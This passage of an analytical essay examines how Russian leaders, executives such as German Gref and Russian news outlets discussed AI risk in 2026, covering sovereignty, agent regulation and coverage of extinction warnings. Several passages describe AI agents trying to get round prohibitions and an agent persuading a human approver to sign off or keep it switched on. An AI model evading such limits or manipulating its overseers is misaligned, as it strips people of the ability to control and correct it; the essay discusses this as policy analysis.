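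He then turned to safety. He said that as AI becomes more autonomous and agents arrive, it could become "an even more powerful tool in human hands", for creation or for harm, including in war. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. The quotation comes from RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека* (2026), whose headline has "weapon" (*oruzhie*) where Putin said "tool" (*orudie*). The words differ by one letter in Russian, but the headline narrows his point, which was about technology in general, with weapons as one case.

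According to Life.ru, he also warned that AI with unlimited access to information systems could multiply the effects of human mistakes and malice. An AI agent acts with whatever permissions its owner has given it. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction may spoil a few records before a colleague notices, but an agent with access to every database could repeat the mistake in all of them within minutes. An intruder who took over the agent would gain the same access without having to break into each system separately.

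Before Putin's speech, Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, had called October 2026 a "black October" because of a sharp rise in attacks on Russian systems, and had said that neural networks made it much easier to find weaknesses in software. Putin recalled the phrase in his speech, according to the business news outlet RBC, and said that incidents involving AI had multiplied worldwide. He wanted effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business, but added that the authorities should not impose excessive bans or try to block technology. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, put this qualification in the first sentence of its report.

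AI agents already sign contracts and make payments, he said, and are forming an "agent economy". He wanted to define which steps an agent may not take without human control. He also wanted insurance to cover the liability of developers, and of the services that use their systems, when AI makes a mistake. According to Kommersant, digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance, an industry group, would agree the rules among themselves and propose them to the government. Sber, a bank and a member of the alliance, would therefore help draft the rules for its own products.

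Putin also said that AI agents "are all becoming smarter and more cunning" and even try to get round certain prohibitions, which does not fit the view of AI as a tool. The state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru, also reported the comment.

He described two ways foreigners could exploit this dependence. Someone abroad could press a button and everything in Russia would stop working or, no less dangerously, they could covertly start using a program in their own interests. He reminded the audience that "our partners simply left" and put Russian companies in a difficult position, according to Kommersant.

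He thought that foreign models could also change how Russians think. In remarks published by RIA Novosti, he told the conference that a model trained on someone else's values would imperceptibly suggest those values to millions of users and shape their consciousness. He therefore urged scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models. Kommersant reported that he called this a question of technological independence and of the sovereignty of "our thinking". He also insisted, in a passage quoted by the state broadcaster RT, that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models.

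### Why dependence is a real danger

The fear that technology could be switched off from abroad comes from experience. In the first weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions and many foreign companies withdrew, some without being legally required to. Oracle and SAP, whose software manages accounts, stock and payrolls for large companies, were among those that stopped selling in Russia. Their customers had to replace systems they had organised their work around.

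Foreign AI services can be cut off in the same way. In July 2026, Prime reported that American AI companies were introducing new restrictions on users from several countries, including Russia, and detecting the methods customers used to get round the ban. That month, Ivan Kopylov, a lead developer at the Russian company MWS AI, advised people to save their conversations with foreign AI services because they could lose access at any moment, RT reported. Losing a chat history is a nuisance, but a country that had handed its contracts, payments and hospital records to foreign AI agents would suffer far more from a cut-off than Russia did in 2022.

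Press coverage of Putin included a small example of dependence on foreign AI. Life.ru, which receives funding from the digital ministry, used a picture its editors had made with ChatGPT to illustrate its report on the multiplying of errors and malice.

Covert use is harder to demonstrate than a cut-off, but buyers have some reason to worry about it. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its inner workings, so a buyer has no sure way to rule out hidden behaviour. The argument about values is also partly right. A model's answers about history or politics depend on the texts and feedback its developers chose for training, and a French or Indian official could object to relying on American choices without any sympathy for Moscow. But a government that can set the values of a national model can also use it to narrow what its own citizens hear, and Putin's phrase about the sovereignty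 of thinking is easily broad enough to cover that.

There is also a reasonable argument for putting dependence first. Foreign suppliers have already cut Russia off and could do so again, and a government can prepare for that with money and engineers, whereas extinction would come from systems that don't exist yet. A country that is not building the most capable models might therefore leave the more speculative danger to the countries that are. But a fatal system built in California would kill people in Russia too. Turchin had made the same point in reverse to the Western readers of his newsletter.

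### When nobody holds the tool

In almost every danger the November speech describes, a person or a state is responsible. A criminal breaks into a power station, an employee gives an agent a bad instruction, or a foreign company switches off its service. Putin treated growing autonomy as making AI a more powerful tool for its user. But as a system becomes more autonomous, its user does less and may understand less of what it is doing. Putin's account does not obviously cover a system that acts against everyone, including its owner.

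Putin's remark about cunning agents is the exception. A program that looks for ways round a prohibition is already doing something its operators tried to prevent, and the argument for existential risk starts from such behaviour. Putin twice told his audience to bear it in mind. In the passages the agencies quoted, he did not suggest that such a system might one day be too capable for people to correct, and he did not mention extinction or superintelligence. He seems to have regarded the problem as a complication for regulators.

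It complicates his own proposals considerably. A limit on an agent's powers can be an instruction the agent is supposed to follow, or a barrier outside the agent, such as a bank that refuses a payment until a person signs for it. The instruction is unreliable if the agent tries to evade prohibitions. The barrier is better, but it is usually software too, and Shadayev had just explained how much easier AI makes it to find weaknesses in software. A sufficiently persuasive agent could also talk the person into signing. Human approval is a sensible precaution with the agents of 2026, but it can't be relied on to control a system more capable than the people who approve its actions.

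Insurance is useful in even fewer cases. Insurers can price losses that are limited and fairly frequent, because the premiums of many customers pay for the accidents of a few. They cannot do this for a disaster that strikes every customer at once, and no payment would compensate anyone for extinction.

Putin's remarks on values come closest to the alignment problem, but he asked whose values a model should have, while alignment researchers ask whether developers can reliably give a model any values at all. If developers can't, even a model trained on all of Russian literature could pursue a goal that no Russian wanted, and developing it in Russia would do little to reduce the danger.

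Putin fears that foreigners will be able to switch Russian systems off, while people who fear extinction worry that nobody will be able to switch AI off. The two fears are compatible in principle, because a Russian operator could hold the switch. But a policy meant to make AI harder for foreigners to interrupt would need to take equal care that Russian operators can still interrupt it easily, and the reports of the speech mention no work on this.

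AI sovereignty could also make international control more difficult. A ban on superintelligence would do little unless countries could check what others were training. Russia, which insists that it alone decides what its models must do, would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres or accept some other form of verification. Putin's call at Valdai for international rules leaves some room for a compromise, but his demand that Russia set its own requirements and his wish to connect AI with defence make one less likely. Every country that builds its own models for fear of dependence also adds a developer to the race that worried Turchin and Denkenberger.

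Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI will remain a tool. If it does, the Kremlin is right to focus on who owns it, because power will belong to whoever has the best systems and can deny them to others. But if developers may lose control of a very capable system, owning it offers little protection, and racing to own one increases the danger. Many people in Washington and Beijing also speak as if AI will remain a tool. In English-speaking countries, though, politicians who assume this have to answer an organised group of opponents.

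### Ministers, parliament and the Church

Other officials have expressed concerns similar to Putin's. On 6 October 2026 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that the authorities and business should limit the powers of AI agents so that they work predictably and do not cause failures, RIA Novosti reported. Shadayev was concerned with cyberattacks. A minister, a member of the Security Council or a deputy in the State Duma may have discussed extinction or superintelligence elsewhere in 2025 or 2026, but these statements give an idea of what senior officials usually mean by the risks of AI.

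In July 2026, Parlamentskaya Gazeta ran a headline about AI agents that read "the greater the autonomy, the stricter the control must be". Few people who fear extinction would object, but they would add that the control has to work on the system in question. If no known method would work on a superintelligence, they would say, the principle is an argument against building one.

Russians seem to share the official preference for keeping people in charge. In a survey that Lenta.ru mentioned in its report on the November speech, 80 per cent thought AI should help with important questions, such as those in medicine or finance, but should not make the decisions. Another 13 per cent would trust it with simple tasks and leave the difficult ones to people. The survey measured how much authority people would willingly give AI, so it is little evidence of whether they fear AI could take authority without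 permission.

The most apocalyptic language of the day came from the Russian Orthodox Church. On the evening of Putin's speech, RBC reported in a headline that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI. The apocalypse is a Christian prophecy, and a believer can expect it without having any view on whether engineers will lose control of AI.

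## How Russian news outlets report the warnings

The outlets that reported Putin's speech in November 2026 had reported a different kind of warning for much of the autumn. On the evening of 7 September, RT's Russian service reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning that losing control of AI could lead to humanity's disappearance. Vesti.ru ran the story 13 minutes later, crediting *The Times* of London, and quoted Hinton's view that developing superintelligence would be "extremely unwise" before scientists agree that people can control it and use it safely. That is close to the demand in the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

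On 23 September RIA Novosti reported a warning from the Turing Institute that people could lose control of AI within five years. The same morning the popular weekly Argumenty i Fakty published five "unexpected" scenarios in which AI could destroy humanity. On 11 October RT covered a study in *The Lancet*, which found that malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict could cause extinction within 75 years.

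Russian politicians also appear in this coverage. On 14 September Vesti.ru ran two headlines about Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and current deputy chairman of the Security Council. In one he said the world had to hope for AI's mercy, and in the other he described a catastrophe that AI could provoke. Having to hope for AI's mercy implies that people no longer control it, so the first headline is closer to the argument for existential risk than Putin's speech was. But Medvedev has made many apocalyptic statements since 2022, mostly about nuclear war, and two headlines are weak evidence that official thinking has changed.

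### From a podcast to a games site

Tracing one story shows how these reports come about. In October 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a podcast interview to Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Soares said he had not paid into his pension for ten years. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Thompson introduced the 50 per cent threshold by asking whether Soares saw a more than 50 per cent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares agreed that this was how it looked to him. To support this view, Soares compared the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will give checkmate.

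Business Insider turned the interview into a story about retirement savings, and Russian sites reported it within hours. Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026) ("Chances of surviving the AI era: under 50%?") appeared at 17:34 Moscow time on 27 October, about four and a half hours before Gioino's article in *Fortune*. The television station Channel Five followed at 19:24. InoSMI, a state-owned site that publishes foreign articles in Russian translation, published its version before dawn on 28 October, and the games site PlayGround ran the story that day.

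InoSMI kept most of what readers need to judge the claim. Its text explained what alignment research is and gave two lower estimates, Hinton's 10 per cent and Hubinger's. It also outlined Soares's reasoning, including a step in which an AI system builds infrastructure that runs without people. It reported that Soares did not consider the outcome inevitable and wanted governments to halt training of general-purpose systems and favour narrow ones, such as those for cancer research. A long passage contrasted him with Elon Musk, who also thinks saving for retirement is pointless, but because he expects AI to make everyone rich.

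The headline was more misleading than the article. It began with *Podschitano* ("Calculated") and gave the risk of humanity's death from AI as more than 50 per cent. The summary beneath it also described Soares as calculating the probability, although the translated text correctly presented it as his opinion. Anyone who saw only the headline could have mistaken a guest's answer on a podcast for the result of a study.

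Channel Five made a cruder mistake. Its headline said an expert had "established" that people would disappear because of AI by 2016, when it meant 2036. Its report also left out Hinton and Hubinger, so viewers couldn't compare Soares's estimate with any other. Life.ru included both and, near the end, Soares's proposal to stop training the most powerful systems. The games site PlayGround.ru had the most careful headline, *Бывший инженер Google и глава MIRI Нейт Соарес оценил риск гибели человечества*, which named Soares, gave his job and used the verb "estimated".

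InoSMI, Life.ru and Channel Five all omitted the most contentious part of the interview. Gioino reports that Soares called superintelligence "frankly more dangerous than nuclear weapons", because a bomb cannot escape and make itself more explosive. Soares also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence, and that with unlimited money he would buy up the chip supply chain and cut everyone off. The Russian sites probably lacked these remarks because Business Insider, which InoSMI was translating, had left them out. The remarks would have mattered to Russian readers in particular, because a country that insists on building its own models might one day face such enforcement.

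None of the three asked a Russian specialist about the estimate. Two other state outlets did, four minutes apart, on the morning of 28 October. Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, spoke to Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and AI at HSE University's computer science faculty. He called the threats real and said some neural-network programs already behave in ways their developers did not expect. He added that this had nothing to do with the robot uprisings of science fiction.

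Most of Kuznetsov's answer was about enforcement. He said a computing system can look like ordinary equipment from outside, and it is hard to tell what it is for without access to its internal processes. Some states would keep to an agreement, he said, while others would carry on and hide the scale of their work. If countries tried to set up an international committee, they would immediately fight over who sat on it and who inspected whom. He did not discuss whether 50 per cent was a sensible figure, but he identified the weak point in Soares's proposal and did so in his own name, to a mass audience.

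RT quoted Igor Bederov, who chairs a security-industry council on technology crime and explained the mechanism better than most of the news reports. He said that extinction in this account would follow if a superintelligence rebuilt the environment for its own tasks and left it unfit for people, rather than from a cinematic revolt. He thought that most serious specialists accept that the risk of losing control is above zero, and he described the work of Soares and his colleagues as conscientious, "but not a prophecy". He said regulation should also protect people from misplaced trust in algorithms, from fraud and from leaks of personal data to foreign services. The concern about leaks is a version of the Kremlin's own worry about dependence. RT's headline gave only Bederov's view that a person must be able to intervene in the work of an AI system, and mentioned neither Soares nor extinction.

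### Lifehacker and Argumenty Nedeli

Lazovsky's September report for Lifehacker gave readers more to consider than most of the Soares stories. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted the report. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 140 million views. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Lazovsky included Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan that would guarantee control over future superintelligent systems, and explained *p(doom)*, researchers' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

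A still from *Terminator 2* appeared above the article. It suggests the film scenario that Kuznetsov and Bederov both took care to set aside, and many readers will have seen the image before reading about self-improving software.

In the Lifehacker report, Lazovsky noted only that experts disagree, whereas an American journalist writing about the same event in Fortune (2026) assessed the warning. The journalist thought that Hubinger's quick agreement underlined its gravity, but complained that Coxon had not supplied enough information or evidence.

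Argumenty Nedeli, a national weekly, instead warned on 24 November of a danger that did not require machines to rebel. Its deputy editor, Viktor Krestyaninov, wrote the article under the headline "How people will hand power to AI themselves". He opened by observing that the "machine uprising" was becoming popular again among Western scientists and technology businessmen.

Krestyaninov's opening presents extinction as a foreign concern, although a Russian had published a book on the subject 18 years earlier. The article then turns to people gradually ceding power to AI, which would also be an existential catastrophe if they could never take that power back, even if nobody died. Some Western researchers fear this more than a sudden takeover. Krestyaninov's article is among the few Russian ones considered here in which a journalist developed an argument about AI and power instead of reporting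 someone else's.

Popular-science sites occasionally do more than summarise the warnings. In her 2023 article on Yudkowsky, Sokovikova compared his view with that of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who denies that systems like ChatGPT will ever be cleverer than people. She called the arguments on Chomsky's side convincing, though again both men were Americans. Her 2024 follow-up, *Нейросети уничтожат человечество. Правда или нет?* ("Neural networks will destroy humanity. True or not?"), explained a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, asked AI specialists, experts on existential risk and successful forecasters of world events to assess the danger.

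### Twenty reports from 2026

A sample of 20 Russian-language items, found by searching for reports on AI as a threat to humanity, gives a rough idea of who usually speaks in them. It includes all the stories described so far except Sokovikova's, and several that treat the subject differently.

Two of the earliest items, from June, were about power and money. CNews, which covers the computer industry, reported the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's reaction to a plan by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for "non-human corporations", which could own assets, hire staff and go to court while AI agents made the main decisions. Harari warned that they could grow into AI states, and compared them to Batavia, the colonial city that the Dutch East India Company governed in the seventeenth century. The games site PlayGround.ru covered a *Financial Times* article on Chad Jones, a Stanford economist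 who had recently joined Anthropic. According to its headline, *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ*, Jones had called a risk of human extinction "optimal" for the sake of superintelligent AI. Economists use the word for the best available trade-off in a model, but readers of a games site may well take it as approval.

In September PlayGround.ru reported Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in *Исследователь Anthropic оценил в более чем 10% вероятность того, что ИИ уничтожит*, and stressed that Anthropic had no clear plan. RuNews24 called Soares's forecast "no joke" in its headline and linked it to a poll in which most Americans thought AI might destroy humanity.

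Three items were based on remarks by Russians. Andrei Masalovich told Argumenty i Fakty on 15 September that AI built on today's algorithms would pose no threat of extinction for at least ten years. Sergei Dudakov, a dean at Tver State University, told TASS that people could prevent a machine uprising by pulling the plug, and Vesti.ru repeated the remark on 2 October. By contrast, the Moscow city news agency Moskva reported, in an undated item, that Mikhail Piradov, a neurologist and vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, had predicted that AI would lead to humanity's death if it escaped society's control. Speaking at a press conference on brain health and longevity, he said that algorithms would think faster and "we simply won't be needed".

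In the table, "affirmed" means that the speaker treats a danger to humanity as real, though the editors may not agree. The coding is based on headlines and summaries, so it would miss a Russian comment that appears only in the body of an item.

| Outlet and date (2026) | Who speaks | Danger to humanity | Russian voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNews, 8 June | Yuval Noah Harari | Redirected to corporate power | No |
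| PlayGround.ru, June | Chad Jones | Redirected to the price worth paying | No |
| RT, 7 September | Geoffrey Hinton | Affirmed | No |
| Vesti.ru, 7 September | Geoffrey Hinton | Affirmed | No |
| Lazovsky, September | Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger | Affirmed | No |
| PlayGround.ru, September | Evan Hubinger | Affirmed | No |
| Argumenty i Fakty, 15 September | Andrei Masalovich | Dismissed for ten years | Yes |
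| RIA Novosti, 23 September | Turing Institute | Affirmed | No |
| Argumenty i Fakty, 23 September | Unnamed scientist | Affirmed | Unclear |
| Vesti.ru, 2 October | Sergei Dudakov | Dismissed | Yes |
| RT, 11 October | Study in *The Lancet* | Affirmed, through misuse | No |
| Life.ru, 27 October | Nate Soares | Affirmed | No |
| Channel Five, 27 October | Nate Soares | Affirmed | No |
| InoSMI, 28 October | Nate Soares | Affirmed | No |
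| PlayGround.ru, 28 October | Nate Soares | Affirmed | No |
| RuNews24, 28 October | Nate Soares | Affirmed | No |
| Zvezda, 28 October | Sergei Kuznetsov, on Soares | Affirmed | Yes |
| RT, 28 October | Igor Bederov, on Soares | Redirected to nearer harms | Yes |
| Argumenty Nedeli, 24 November | Viktor Krestyaninov | Redirected to surrender of power | Yes |
| Moskva, undated | Mikhail Piradov | Affirmed | Yes |

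The main speakers are foreigners in 13 items, Russians in six and an unnamed scientist in one. They affirm the danger in 14 items, redirect it in four and dismiss it in two. Foreigners affirm it in 11 of their 13 items. Of the six Russians, two affirm it, two redirect it and two dismiss it. No item openly mocks the fear, though Dudakov's advice comes close. Only three of the Russians were clearly responding to a warning from abroad. Kuznetsov and Bederov were responding to Soares, and Krestyaninov to a Western trend.

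These numbers are small and depend on how the sample was collected. A search for stories about AI destroying humanity will mostly find people who think it might, so the 14 affirmations do not show how often Russian outlets take the danger seriously in their AI coverage as a whole. Seven of the 20 items concern one interview. The sample includes nothing from 2025 or from the business dailies Kommersant and Vedomosti, and it includes TASS only through Vesti.ru. A random sample of articles from a complete news archive could properly measure the share of foreign and Russian speakers. This sample does show that the usual item relays a warning, and that editors can find a Russian specialist within a day when they want one.

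### Discrediting the West or attracting readers

A possible political explanation for this pattern is that Russian editors, especially those employed by the state, may like foreign predictions of doom because such predictions make American technology companies look reckless. Some of the coverage fits this explanation. PlayGround's headline about Jones presented an Anthropic economist as someone who would gamble with human survival, and its story on Hubinger emphasised the company's lack of a plan. InoSMI interrupted the Soares translation with a link to another article, whose headline presented "just shut up" as Washington's message to the heads of AI companies.

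But several facts don't fit this explanation. If state editors were using the danger as a weapon, they should affirm it more often than other editors do. Six of the eight items from RIA Novosti, InoSMI, RT, Vesti.ru and Zvezda affirmed it, compared with eight of the 12 from other outlets, which is hardly a difference in a sample this size. State editors would also have had little reason to publish Dudakov's reassurance, or to ask Bederov for a comment that made the American warning sound less alarming. The harshest headline about an American company came from a games site.

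The Soares story allows a better test because outlets outside Russia covered it too, and the Russian stories look much like theirs. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which has no obvious interest in helping Moscow discredit American companies, published its version on 29 October under the headline "Everyone will die". Like Life.ru and InoSMI, it included the detail about the pension, the 50 per cent figure, the comparison with Hinton and Hubinger, the call for narrow systems and the statement that the outcome was not inevitable. In the United States, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) used the same detail about the pension, and its full headline ended with the prediction that "We're All Going to Die".

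That favours the simpler explanation, that editors print what attracts readers. A story about a man who has stopped saving for old age because he expects the world to end would attract readers in any language. The editors' changes to the wording also support this explanation. InoSMI's "calculated" and Channel Five's "established" made an opinion sound more certain but didn't make an American company look any worse. Moskva did the same to a Russian, Piradov. The agency dropped his condition about losing control and announced in its headline that AI would lead to humanity's death. No foreign company was involved, so the motive was presumably to get a striking headline.

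Cost probably matters as well. One employee can rewrite a Business Insider article in about an hour, while finding a scientist who has thought about superintelligence takes longer, and the scientist may give a cautious answer. None of these outlets has explained its choices, and without audience figures the commercial motive is an inference from the headlines.

A weaker version of the political explanation is still possible. InoSMI chooses which foreign articles to translate, and its selection could be slanted even if each translation is accurate. Checking this would require comparing everything it translated about AI with everything it could have translated. RT also seems to adjust its coverage to the audience. On the day its Russian service led with Bederov's sober remark about human intervention, RT en Español's *La sombría predicción de cómo y cuándo la IA extinguirá* (2026) gave readers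 in Spain and Latin America a grim prediction of how and when AI would wipe out humanity. If RT was using Soares's warning to frighten anyone that day, its Spanish-speaking readers got the more frightening version. But the difference may reflect two editors' tastes, and RT's Russian Telegram channel had already carried Soares's claim.

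## German Gref and other technology executives

German Gref is probably the Russian whom news outlets quote most often about AI, apart from Putin. He was economy minister from 2000 to 2007 and has run the state-controlled bank Sber ever since. Sber develops GigaChat, one of the main Russian families of language models, and organises AI Journey. Gref therefore has a commercial interest in the technology whose future journalists ask him to predict.

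In July 2023 Gref said Sberbank put about $1 billion a year into AI and got about $3 billion back, according to Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback*. Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025) reported that the bank planned to invest 350 billion roubles in AI in 2026, more than double the previous year's 150 billion. Gref expected AI to bring the bank 550 billion roubles in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025).

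With so much money committed to AI, Gref has a reason to play down its dangers. That is a good reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also sell AI, yet they signed the extinction statement. Gref doesn't avoid every unwelcome subject either, and in December 2024 he acknowledged that the Russian economy was slowing (Fortune, 2024).

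### How Gref's view has changed since 2023

In a light exchange at the July 2023 meeting, Putin asked whether AI would ever replace Gref as head of the bank. Interfax quoted Gref as answering, "I hope not in my lifetime, but everything is moving in that direction."

In March 2024 Gref told an audience of young people that everyone had greatly underestimated AI. He said that he and others used to claim that creativity, and the ability to make something new from existing information, would always belong to people, but that the previous year had proved them wrong. *We grossly underestimated artificial intelligence* (World Youth Festival, 2024) summarises the lecture. He also predicted systems that would split a large task into smaller ones and organise the work themselves, much as today's AI agents do.

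A participant from Kazan asked whether it was time to set up a laboratory to protect data from AI itself. Gref replied that Sber had a "red team" of authorised hackers who try to break its products, and another team that develops defences. Such teams find weaknesses that an intruder could use, but researchers need other tests to find out whether a model might act against its owner's wishes.

Gref made his most personal remarks on 23 October 2026, at a conference of Sber's corporate university. Prime reported that about two years earlier he had been in crisis over AI. He had understood where the technology was heading, but not which functions it would master, where the limit was or what would be left for people. He said this was because the tool people had invented was starting to become *subyektny*, or to have some agency of its own. He said that he and others had since come out of the crisis,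 although new anxieties had appeared.

He has therefore become calmer, even though by his own account the cause of his anxiety has grown. In June 2026 he said that AI was ceasing to be merely a tool and becoming a full participant in the economy, according to www1.ru's *Gref Announces a New Era of Management* (2026). It is unclear from the reports why his view changed. He may have grown used to the idea, or been reassured by two years of running AI across a large bank without a disaster.

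Even at its worst, Gref's anxiety seems to have been about what people would have left to do, and he did not mention their survival. He may have commented on the pause letter or the extinction statement of 2023, but no such comment is known. The closest he has come to giving a view on a pause is an argument about competition he made in June 2026.

### Models that learn from human knowledge

In the same October speech, Gref called today's AI a "baby", however frightening or advanced it might seem. According to RIA Novosti, he reasoned that almost all current AI consists of large language models, which learn from human language and are therefore a product of what people already know. He said these models are faster than people, miss nothing and detect every pattern, but cover only the intellect and have nothing to do with feelings or emotional intelligence. Vesti.ru took him to mean that current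 models have limited potential.

The premise is only partly true. Developers first train a model on human texts, but they then have it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs and proofs, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. At this stage the model learns from its own attempts, some of which may contain ideas that no person has written down.

Learning from human knowledge also doesn't prevent a system from adding to it. Four weeks after Gref spoke, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The community around Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified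 the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof shows that a model trained largely on human mathematics can help reach a result that mathematicians had not reached before. It doesn't show that AI can do without people, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

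AI's lack of feelings is not very reassuring either, because a system can learn what frightens or flatters people without feeling anything itself, and that would be enough to talk an operator into leaving it switched on. Gref had told the audience in 2024 that generative AI understood all the emotional nuances of language. His comparison of AI to a baby also suggests that it will grow up, and he himself said it was a child "for now".

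### Combining people and AI

On 24 September 2026, at Sber's technology conference GigaConf, Gref predicted that the next models would be declared AGI. He said there would be no "monster" that replaced the human mind, according to the Nizhny Novgorod site V gorode N, which took his remarks from TASS. He thought the next problem would be how to combine a person with AI so that the person could use all the AI's abilities naturally in complex thinking. He expected this breakthrough sometime between the 2030s and the 2040s.

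These dates leave a gap of several years, perhaps more than a decade, in which AGI would exist but people would not yet have merged with it. Those who fear extinction worry about this period. Gref could answer that he was predicting only what companies would announce, and that a model they called AGI might fall well short of human ability. That would shorten the gap, but he would still need a reason to think that merging will come before systems that do not need a human partner.

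Merging would also have to be more attractive than leaving people out, and Sber's experience suggests the opposite. By February 2026 AI was making 99.9 per cent of the bank's decisions about individual customers and an average of 75 per cent of those about companies, excluding two products. Gref said that losses on lending were 60 per cent lower than with manual work, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). By November the figure for companies had reached about 80 per cent, and Infox.ru reported his view that AI's decisions were faster, more accurate and less wasteful. If a bank does better when it takes people out of a decision, its competitors have a strong reason to do the same.

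This is much less serious than losing control of a superintelligence. A lending model does one narrow job, the bank can absorb a bad loan, and Gref says Sber would calmly give up algorithms if it needed to. But giving them up becomes harder as the people who used to do the work leave. In 2025 Gref announced that Sber would cut 20 per cent of its staff after using AI to identify "inefficient" employees (The Moscow Times, *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff*, 2025). Turchin and Denkenberger had warned about this kind of dependence on a much larger scale.

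On 29 September Gref told Lenta.ru that AI might in time take over all mathematical logic that can be turned into algorithms, but that the questions "what to do?" and "why?" would always remain with people. This does not address the standard argument for existential risk, in which people set the goal and the danger comes from what a capable system does to reach it.

In the same interview he said creativity was beyond AI, although he had abandoned that view in 2024. His forecasts for his own bank, Sber, vary too. In February 2026 he could think of no banking function that AI would be unable to run autonomously within five years. In November he did not expect Sber to be much more autonomous by 2029, because AI could not yet be trusted to rethink the basis of a business model. Both forecasts could come true if most of the change happened after 2029, but they give very different impressions of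 the next few years.

### The speed of progress

Gref's concern about speed is his best-supported claim. In the October speech he called the pace of AI development probably one of the greatest challenges of the day. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since estimated this pace in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. On its mostly software-related tasks, the length of task that a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months.

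At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year. METR found that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, they would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Another year would bring them to about 2,700 hours, more than most people work in a year, but nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

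This makes Gref's forecast of 29 September look bold. At the Moscow Startup Summit he said he was not very worried about his own job, since he did not see AI replacing the head of a company in the next ten years. He was more concerned about his employees, and said he spent a lot of time thinking up new businesses for people no longer needed in banking, RIA Novosti reported. METR's tasks are a poor model of running a bank, which involves judging people, bearing legal responsibility and rarely getting a clear answer, and a system that fails half the time would be useless as a chief executive. Gref may well keep his title for ten years, but a forecast that long depends on progress slowing sharply, or on law and custom keeping AI from doing work it could do.

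At the St Petersburg International Economic Forum on 6 June 2026, Gref described AI as the first technology that had set out to hack the human brain. He said it was doing so at a terrifying speed, and that people could not adapt themselves or their institutions quickly enough. He concluded that people who concentrate on the risks instead of trying to master the process make themselves victims and could lose the race. His example was Europe, which he said had started managing risks in advance and had dropped out of the competition, according to RT en Español's *Director del mayor banco ruso* (2026).

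Slowing AI down could give institutions time to catch up, but Gref objects that whoever slows down alone falls behind. This is a strong argument against a pause in one country, but a weaker one against the pause campaigners have asked for, which would bind all laboratories and let others check compliance. Europe is also a doubtful example, because money, energy and the size of its technology companies matter as well as its rules. Russia has regulated AI lightly and has also fallen behind. Gref reportedly put it six to eight months behind China, mainly because it lacks computing power.

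On the same trip, Gref warned of a "huge risk" that someone would use AI to gain a critical lead in military technology, and compared the present with the Manhattan Project. The quotation comes from CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI military applications*, a page that compiles extracts from videos, so it is weaker evidence than the agency reports. If it is accurate, Gref, much like Putin, fears most that a rival will gain such a lead first.

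### Other executives

Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy at Sber, drew a similar comparison when he spoke of a new "nuclear club", and he told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski that Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI. He is almost certainly aware of the larger question. In 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject popular, he, the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev and others published a book in Russian on "strong" AI, an older term for AGI, subtitled "On the approaches to superintelligence".

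On 15 June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement, Russia's main business forum, in St Petersburg, held a session called "The Onset of the Singularity: AI vs Humankind and the New Reality". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow. Bagandov (2023) photographed one of the participants, Semyon Budenny, who led Sber's work on advanced AI technologies and a research group at AIRI, a Moscow AI institute with close ties to the bank. It is unclear what Budenny argued, but the organisers evidently thought the subject would interest businesspeople.

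Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at Yandex, compared the Future of Life Institute to a cult in a Telegram post. This is the clearest known comment on the warnings from anyone at Yandex, but it is weak evidence of what the company's engineers or owners believe.

It is unclear what position two other well-known figures, Eugene Kaspersky and Igor Ashmanov, take on extinction by AI, though both give so many interviews that one or the other may well have discussed it. Kaspersky's company makes antivirus software. Ashmanov is a search-technology entrepreneur who has sat on the presidential human rights council and is best known for warning about surveillance and the mass collection of personal data.

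### The industry's ethics code

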